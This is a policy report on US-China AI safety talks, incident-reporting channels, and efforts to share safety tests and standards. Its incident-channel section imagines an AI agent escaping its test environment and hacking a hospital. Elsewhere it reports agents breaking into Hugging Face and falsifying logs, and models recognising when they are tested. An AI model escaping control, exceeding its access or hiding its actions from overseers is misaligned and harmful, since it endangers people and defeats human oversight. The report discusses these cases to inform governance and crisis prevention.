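Xiao doesn't deny the rivalry. She calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow measures, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and a way to communicate about incidents. The United States could adopt these while keeping its chip controls. They wouldn't make companies worried about competition test their models for longer, but they would make the next escaped agent less likely to start a crisis between governments.

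## What have China and the United States agreed on AI risks?

China and the United States have put three commitments on AI risks in writing. In 2024 they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. None of these commitments limits what a company may build or requires anyone to test a model. Officials have claimed further commitments, most recently after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but only in interviews and at press conferences.

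### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open an official AI dialogue when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Former American officials disagree about how much Beijing wanted it. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing initially gave the idea a "cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls, and agreed when it saw little downside in talking. McGuire, who served on the same council, writes that Beijing has long sought such a dialogue. The disagreement matters for bargaining because a government that badly wants talks may make concessions to get them.

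The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's science ministry and its main AI regulators took part only as supporting agencies.

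The two teams also had different ideas of what the meeting was for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Americans treated it as a specialised discussion of a dangerous technology, while the Chinese saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans had wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese complaints about chip controls made sense if the purpose was to improve relations, but to the Americans they looked like changing the subject.

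In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most specific promise the two countries have made about AI. But it covers only the final decision, so an AI system could sort the warning data, estimate how much time is left and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might simply approve the recommendation.

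Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the promise to other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, AI Safety in China reports. He also wants China and the United States to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command and control systems, where he considers a total ban unrealistic. The two countries have had no regular forum for negotiating such details. They last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

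### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks for two years. Vice President JD Vance and other senior members of the new Trump administration openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed their minds in the spring of 2026 by showing them that the United States was vulnerable too.

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, but it gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda by calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

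Achieving Bessent's aim would require much more from China than from the United States, because Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights of their best models.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, with Bessent leading the American side. But China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

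Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks helps because those talks are held often and both presidents care about them. But it also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chips, and overseen by officials whose main job is trade. If the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue could end too. The two countries have extended their trade truce only until about 10 January 2027.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed on AI, both of which appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

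| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
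| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that negotiators probably settled the wording together. The main difference is what they call AI. The Trump administration's term is "super intelligence", and the White House said that China had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese government kept writing "AI".

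Neither version defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

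On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

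The next day, back in Washington, Trump sounded more worried. He said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could range from a testing requirement to a commitment to further talks. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

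Bessent made a more specific claim on CNBC the same day. He said the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
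- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These rules would have very different effects. Suppose an officer orders an attack and then lets a swarm of drones choose its own targets. The attack breaks the first rule but satisfies the third, because a human launched it. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. The difference matters in practice because the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier.

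It isn't clear that China accepts any of the three. Xi's remark about human control, as Global Times relayed it from Xinhua, concerned AI in general. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding, or he may have interpreted a general phrase as a military promise. The White House didn't answer Frudd's request for comment before he published.

In May, McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. A binding version of Bessent's first rule would prove him wrong. The third rule is hardly a counterexample, because neither army would give up much by following it.

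Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day, and the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They could use it to discuss Sun's proposal, since it would include Russia. But the Arms Control Association doesn't list AI among the subjects the three leaders discussed, and their joint statement set out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

As of 22 November, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised, but there is no public sign that it included the discussion of testing that Bessent expected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

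### How an incident channel would have to work

The incident channel is probably the most useful thing the two countries have agreed on, but so far they have published only their intention to create it. To see what the channel needs, suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from the test environment, looks for more computing power and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It changes the administrators' passwords, and the staff can no longer open patient records.

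The US government can warn China only if it knows about the escape. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The accord that American companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary, so it doesn't impose such a requirement. If a Chinese company's agent had escaped instead, the company might not know whether to report it, because TC260's guide to AI emergencies has no category for loss of control.

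The company may also not know what its agent did. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An executive facing lawsuits has a reason to wait until the facts are certain, but the hospital needs a warning long before then. A rule should therefore require companies to report a suspected escape within hours and let them correct the details later.

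Once Washington knows, it has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would mean Washington calls as soon as it learns that the agent is in the hospital's network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If that were the threshold, Washington might wait until patients were already in danger.

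Triolo's threshold is better for the hospital, but it would produce more calls, and each one would reveal an American company's failure to a rival government. The two countries could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging short warnings about any unauthorised access and senior officials getting involved only if there was serious harm. The governments have not yet published a decision on which threshold to use.

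The warning also has to reach someone who can use it. The hospital's engineers need to know which internet addresses the agent is using, what it has changed, whether other copies are running and how to lock it out, and a treasury or commerce official can't tell them. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. CAISI would be a natural choice for the United States. China has several candidates, including the CAC and CnAISDA, but neither government has publicly named a contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

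Secrecy is harder to deal with. To explain how the agent got in, the American company might have to reveal an unfixed software flaw, which China's security services could use elsewhere. The hospital would have to describe its weak points to a country that also spies on China. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The first message could leave out most of that information, because the hospital can block an internet address without learning how the model works. The two governments would still need a rule against using a warning for espionage or as grounds for sanctions, because otherwise officials on both sides would have a good reason to keep quiet.

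Finally, the technical staff need a way to reach the two presidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly go to the leaders. An incident at one hospital probably wouldn't qualify at first, but it might if the agent spread to dozens of hospitals or if Chinese officials began to suspect a deliberate attack.

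At that point Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the Americans. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call and blame an escaped agent. The warning would be more credible if it came before the damage and included details that the Chinese could check in the hospital's records. It would help even more if technical staff on both sides had already worked together on smaller incidents.

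The channel would help least against criminals who use open models. If someone in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and uses it to attack an American hospital, Moonshot won't know about the attack, so it can't report it. But Sisson includes deliberate attacks among the incidents the two countries might discuss, so the United States could at least use the channel to ask China for help with the investigation.

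The two governments could use exercises to find these problems before a real accident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks ahead of the May summit. Officials could rehearse the Chengdu case in an afternoon, using an invented hospital and no secret information. They would learn whether the Americans knew whom to call and whether the Chinese contact could get permission to answer.

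### Chips for safety

A "chips for safety" bargain could make some of these gaps easier to close. The United States would relax its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. A supporter could argue that when Washington licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, it should ask for safety measures instead of a share of the revenue.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, wants the United States to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. McGuire agrees and would keep export controls out of the dialogue.

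One problem is timing. If Washington licensed 75,000 chips in exchange for a promise to test every strong Chinese model for biological misuse, the chips could be running within months. Washington would need much longer to learn whether Chinese companies were testing properly, and it couldn't take the chips back if they weren't. In the meantime, the chips would help those companies build more capable models, which would make any failure to test them more dangerous.

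The bargain could also weaken China's incentive to take precautions on its own. Chinese officials already have reasons to prevent a loss of control over AI or a biological attack. If the United States rewards China for precautions it would have taken anyway, Beijing may withhold further ones until it gets a better offer. It might also abandon the rewarded precautions when a trade dispute interrupts the rewards.

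Neither government seems ready to make the trade. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced chip it can buy with a licence. Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. The best American chips would tempt China more, but the United States is not offering to sell them to China.

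Keeping chips out of the discussions will be difficult, though. The September dialogue was part of trade talks, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States restricted China's access to rented chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

### How much should the talks try to do?

McGuire expects very little from negotiation for now. He argues that Beijing won't accept real limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up. He also compares AI agreements to arms control, which China has long distrusted. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

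He also thinks that Chinese leaders lack an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty limiting nuclear tests. He doesn't want to wait for an AI disaster to prompt similar agreements, so he recommends narrow safety talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He argues that China would see limits on both countries as a good deal if it were falling far behind and feared American AI.

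McGuire's own evidence points to a weakness in this plan. If Chinese strategists believe the Soviet Union lost by making concessions, they may be especially unwilling to sign an agreement when China is weak. It is also unclear why Washington would accept limits on its own models after gaining a two-year lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models "dangerous".

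McGuire is more convincing about what the talks can achieve soon. After the September summit, he told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He also said a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Singer is more hopeful because he thinks China has changed since Geneva. He points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described as similar to his company's. This is good evidence that some Chinese scientists take these risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the officials who negotiate do. Singer wants the two sides to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, without revealing how they get models to disclose sensitive data or sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants the US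 government to consult the leading AI companies so that it doesn't give away secrets by accident.

His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that he had "very low expectations" for a grand bargain or a hotline that both sides would use as soon as something went wrong. He also prefers technical talks on testing. He argues that Chinese companies already put a lot of effort into following their government's rules and do much less voluntary testing for extreme risks than American companies. The United States benefits if China's own tests improve, because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans.

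Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about whether China shares the American fear that terrorists will use AI. Sheehan suspects it doesn't, because Chinese leaders worry mainly about the United States and think of terrorism as a domestic problem. Gewirtz replies that the Chinese Communist Party plans obsessively for the worst case. He thinks the party has worried less about AI and biological weapons because it doubted that AI added much to existing dangers.

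Bessent said the talks were about non-state actors, which is the subject that interests Beijing least if Sheehan is right. If Gewirtz is right, evidence of what new models can do might change minds in China, as Mythos seems to have done in the United States. The United States could easily test this by presenting such evidence in the dialogue, with the dangerous details removed.

Chinese scholars mostly agree that the talks should be narrow, but they put more weight on equal treatment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command as proper subjects for the talks. She insists that both sides share what they know about incidents and testing, and says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Washington would find her demand for sharing hard to meet, because Chinese testers can't download and examine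 Claude the way American testers can with Kimi K3.

Cai also wants developing countries to have a say, so that AI governance doesn't become a closed club. On the first day of Trump's Beijing visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an influential foreign policy think tank, published an essay with a different emphasis, arguing that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. The essay cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly the risks were growing and warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological or financial crises.

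Another choice is whether to begin with common definitions or with red lines. Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xiao also recommends talks on terminology, while Sun's nuclear proposal centres on red lines. The incident channel needs definitions first, because officials can't report an incident until they know what counts as one. Red lines make more sense as a starting point for nuclear command, where the two countries already agree on the principle and there are few systems.

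Beijing could make this easier by saying what it wants. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, complained in 2026 that China had not published a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue and had let the United States shape many of the proposed topics. China could start with the incident channel by naming its technical contact and publishing the threshold it would accept. Neither step would require Washington to make a concession on chips.

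## Could China and other countries share safety standards and tests?

China and other countries already share much of the vocabulary of AI safety and some of the tests. They don't accept each other's test results, and they have agreed on almost no limits. Coordination can go to four depths, each of which needs more trust than the one before:

- Shared terms: both sides mean the same thing by words such as "incident".
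- Shared test methods: both run a test in the same way, so that they can compare the scores.
- Mutual recognition: one country accepts a test done in another country and doesn't repeat it.
- Common limits: both agree on a result at which a developer must stop.

### What exists at each depth

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 alongside the United States, Britain and the EU. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern for frontier AI. Some definitions have also converged without negotiation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. This is very close to the definition published in 2024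 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

The US-China incident channel has no published definition of an incident, so this definition would be a convenient start. However, it only covers events that have caused harm, so it might leave out an escaped agent that hadn't damaged anything yet. The OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could lead to harm, and the channel would need a similar term.

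Test methods spread mainly through publication. Chinese laboratories use American benchmarks, and anyone can download Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AISI. But there is no public record of a Chinese government body testing a model jointly with an American or European one.

China and Western countries don't recognize each other's tests for dangerous AI capabilities. Governments already do something similar for computer security products. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, member countries accept certificates from each other's approved laboratories, though only up to a fairly modest level of testing. The members include the United States but not China.

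The two countries' only written limit is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which doesn't restrict any AI model.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The frameworks that developers and regulators use look quite different, so the table compares the 2025 versions of three of them on a single danger, AI help with biological weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the first for Chinese developers. The second is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the AI Act. The third is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

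| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | EU code of practice | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Lower barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents | Much lower barriers for malicious actors, or much greater damage from an attack | "High": real help for novices in creating known threats. "Critical": help for experts with highly dangerous new ones, or doing the whole job without humans |
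| The tests | Named public benchmarks | The developer's choice, but up to the state of the art and normally with outside evaluators | The developer's choice, including questions on laboratory work |
| The response | Yellow line: more protection and oversight. Red line: possible limits on development or release | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
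| Who can enforce it | Only the developer | The European Commission, through the AI Act | OpenAI, and California, which can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework |

The definitions are similar, and the tests overlap more than they appear to in the table. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies two of the Shanghai framework's benchmarks as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which are both American. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous but not dangerous itself, and LAB-Bench covers practical biology research. OpenAI has used an adapted version of LAB-Bench's questions on laboratory protocols in its own tests.

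The early results were also similar, and both the Shanghai laboratory and OpenAI chose caution because their tests were inconclusive. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said firmer conclusions would need more detailed study. A few weeks later OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five risk areas but not biology, so it doesn't show how newer models would do on biological risks.

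### Which differences are only wording?

The Shanghai framework's colours and OpenAI's levels differ mostly in wording. Suppose a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, but a filter reliably blocks such requests. OpenAI would rate the model High, because its levels describe what a model can do before any safeguards, and would release it with the filter. The Shanghai framework's red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, so the model would probably be yellow, and its developer could also release it with the filter.

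*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced the yellow line, presents it as a way to complement and extend policies such as Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, also has something like a yellow line. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets a shared threshold for models that would meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors need to cause biological harm. Because these actors would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, crossing the threshold should mainly lead to more assessment or more safeguards.

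The three frameworks also share the weakness of not giving a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but can't support consistent enforcement. Two honest testers could get the same score from the same model on the same questions and still disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. The problem may be getting worse. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

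*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common scale based on expected harm. An analyst lists the ways an attack could turn out, multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would cause, and adds up the results. In an invented example, a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, so the expected harm is ten deaths a year. If a new model raises the chance to 3 in 10,000, it adds 20 expected deaths a year, for a total of 30.

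China and the EU could agree on a limit in these terms and still use their own tests. But nobody can measure such small probabilities well, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A common scale would still help the two sides see whether they disagreed about the model, the attackers or the number of deaths they would accept.

### Which differences are substantial?

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese framework that Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai, recommends comparing a new open model with existing tools and closed models, so its baseline changes over time. If those already offer the same abilities cheaply, the new model adds little risk.

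With a moving baseline, each of ten successive releases can pass because it adds only a little danger, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. To catch this, Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids the problem, but its framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which can have a similar effect. A Chinese release without such safeguards could therefore lower the standard at an American company, and an American release could do the same under a Chinese policy with the same exception.

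Open release creates another difference. For models with published weights, Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds and tests in which the developer tries to remove the safeguards and find the most harm the model can do. They cite OpenAI's 2025 work on its own open models as an example. A yellow-zone model should have a staged or restricted release, and a red-zone model should not be released until its developer has evaluated it again. This is stricter than what most open developers in any country do now.

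However, their threshold also depends on how well a society can withstand the harm. They give the example of companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. If China required these checks and a neighbouring country didn't, the same model might be acceptable in China but not in the other country, even though anyone in either could download it. An outbreak can also cross borders, so a common limit for biological weapons would have to protect the countries with the weakest defences.

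The largest difference is in commitment. OpenAI has published a policy for its own models, while the framework by Tse and colleagues is a set of recommendations, and helping to write it doesn't oblige Z.ai to follow it. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) listed a framework for each of five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that tests models for dangerous abilities, has an undated list of twelve companies that also includes no Chinese ones.

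The new framework would mean more if Z.ai applied it in public to its next strong model. Z.ai could publish the biology results with and without safeguards, say which zone the model was in and explain the release decision. Other developers could then copy the procedure or criticise it.

### Standards bodies

The most established place to write common standards is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. China and the United States are both members. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and an American organisation runs its secretariat. Its standards include a common vocabulary and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. China adopted that standard as a national standard in 2024.

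These are real common standards, but they deal with management. A company can have an excellent procedure for recording risks without knowing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. ISO standards also usually take years to agree, while a test for frontier models can be out of date within months. The committee is therefore better suited to agreeing on terms and rules for documenting tests than to setting the tests themselves.

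Countries can also use standards against each other in trade disputes. World Trade Organization rules direct countries to base their requirements on international standards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how Chinese organisations pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which helped China justify imposing them on foreign companies. Such misuse is the exception, according to the paper, but an American official still has some reason to ask who would gain from a proposed safety standard.

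China's interest in mutual recognition comes from TC260. At the first meeting of its AI safety working group on 31 March 2026, the chair, Zhou Bowen, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI. This was a single remark, and the priorities TC260 published four days later didn't include the idea. But Zhou also heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs such evaluations.

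In November, the World Internet Conference also called for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and CAICT, but no American AI developer.

If the EU wanted to accept a Chinese biology test of a new model, European officials would need to know which version the laboratory had tested, what tools the model had, how hard the testers had tried to get around the safeguards, and whether anyone had put pressure on the testers. CAICT's published results would not meet the first requirement because they usually leave out the models' names. CAICT could publish the names without waiting for an international agreement.

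Mutual recognition would also require more trust from China than from the West, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. If a Chinese model has open weights, a European laboratory can repeat the test, so accepting the Chinese result mainly saves time and money. China can't repeat tests of a closed American model, so it would have to trust the American testers or get access from the developer.

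### The network of testing institutes

The governments that test frontier models have their own network, founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. For a pilot exercise they used two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

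China is not a member of the network. It had no obvious institution to represent it when the network began. CnAISDA has since taken on that role abroad, but as of June 2025 it didn't test models itself. Chinese membership would also be politically difficult for American officials, who would have to explain why they were helping a rival with its tests.

China could take part in some of the network's work without being a member. The network could publish the instructions for a joint test of an open model, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the same test and publish its scores. If the results differed, the testers could check whether their settings explained the difference. This would be most useful for ordinary refusal tests and simple agent tasks, where publishing the questions does little harm.

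A shortage of capable testers limits all these plans. The World Internet Conference assessed the preparedness of 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Recognising foreign tests might help countries without their own laboratories most, though these countries would also be the least able to spot a flawed test.

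### Scientists who already work together

Scientists have gone further than governments in agreeing on terms and proposing limits. The most official example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and the writers included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment.

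The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. China's participation therefore shows that a Chinese nominee could work on a shared account of the evidence, but it does not show that Beijing has accepted any obligations.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise tests. If China and Britain shared a test that a model could recognise, they might agree on a wrong result.

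The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more willing to propose limits. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin started them in 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines for AI systems:

- An AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
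- It should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It should not consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The red lines show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what AI should never do. The lines would be hard to enforce as written, because the word "substantially" raises the same problem as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's agents may have crossed the cyberattack line when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, depending on what counts as serious harm. The signatories cannot impose penalties.

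At the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, participants called on countries to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that non-state actors with limited technical skills could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Zhipu's release of the GLM-5.3 weights about four months later makes that forecast more plausible.

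The Singapore Consensus, which covers research priorities, was first written in 2025 by scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. A second edition came out in July 2026. The first edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also looked for research that competitors could share because it would benefit them all. Shared research is easier to agree on than limits, since nobody has to give up a product. Tse and colleagues used the 2026 edition in their framework, so at least one Chinese developer has put its name to guidance that draws on this work.

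### Britain, the EU and Singapore

China could also work with countries other than the United States, and some of them may find cooperation easier. Britain invited China to Bletchley, provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and hosted the scientists in London. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led the World Internet Conference's report with Zeng Yi, and a member of the British Standards Institution contributed. But the British government tested Kimi K3 with the Americans and without a Chinese partner, so officials in Beijing may not see Britain's AISI as neutral.

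Unlike Britain and Singapore, the EU has a large market with binding rules. A Chinese developer that puts a sufficiently powerful model on that market has to follow the rules on systemic risk, even if the model is open. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice in August 2025, but signing isn't the only way to comply. METR (2025) has published an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. Alibaba could write a similar framework for Qwen and use it everywhere. This might bring Chinese practice closer to Europe's without a treaty, but only if the EU enforced its rules on Chinese companies and they stayed in the market.

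In Munich in early 2026, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on preparing for AI crises. Such unofficial meetings let experts try out ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose. However, the participants can't guarantee that a ministry will respond in a crisis.

Singapore is probably best placed to connect the two groups. It belongs to the testing network, develops its own testing software and has brought Chinese and American scientists together for the consensus. It could invite Chinese testers to repeat one of the network's exercises without asking Washington to admit China as a member.

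### What can rivals share safely?

Some cooperation on safety could help a rival build more dangerous AI. Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways this could go wrong. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give someone the chance to plant a backdoor. They apply these to four kinds of work:

- Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It seldom improves the model, but inspectors might learn about a data centre's security.
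- Protocols are agreed procedures, such as when to report an incident or how to write a safety framework. They mostly put existing knowledge in order, so there is little to leak.
- Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computers. Software for running tests is fairly safe to share, but people could use a shared computing cluster to build dangerous systems.
- Evaluation means developing and running the tests themselves. A test for false statements is harmless to share, but a test for cyberattacks may reveal secrets.

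Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't reject the other two. Two of them, Siddiqui and McGurk, have an interest in the subject because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which helps organise the scientists' dialogues. The group also leaves the benefits for later research, so the safest topics on their list could turn out to be the least useful. For example, a common form for reporting incidents reveals almost no sensitive information, but it won't detect a model that can design a pathogen.

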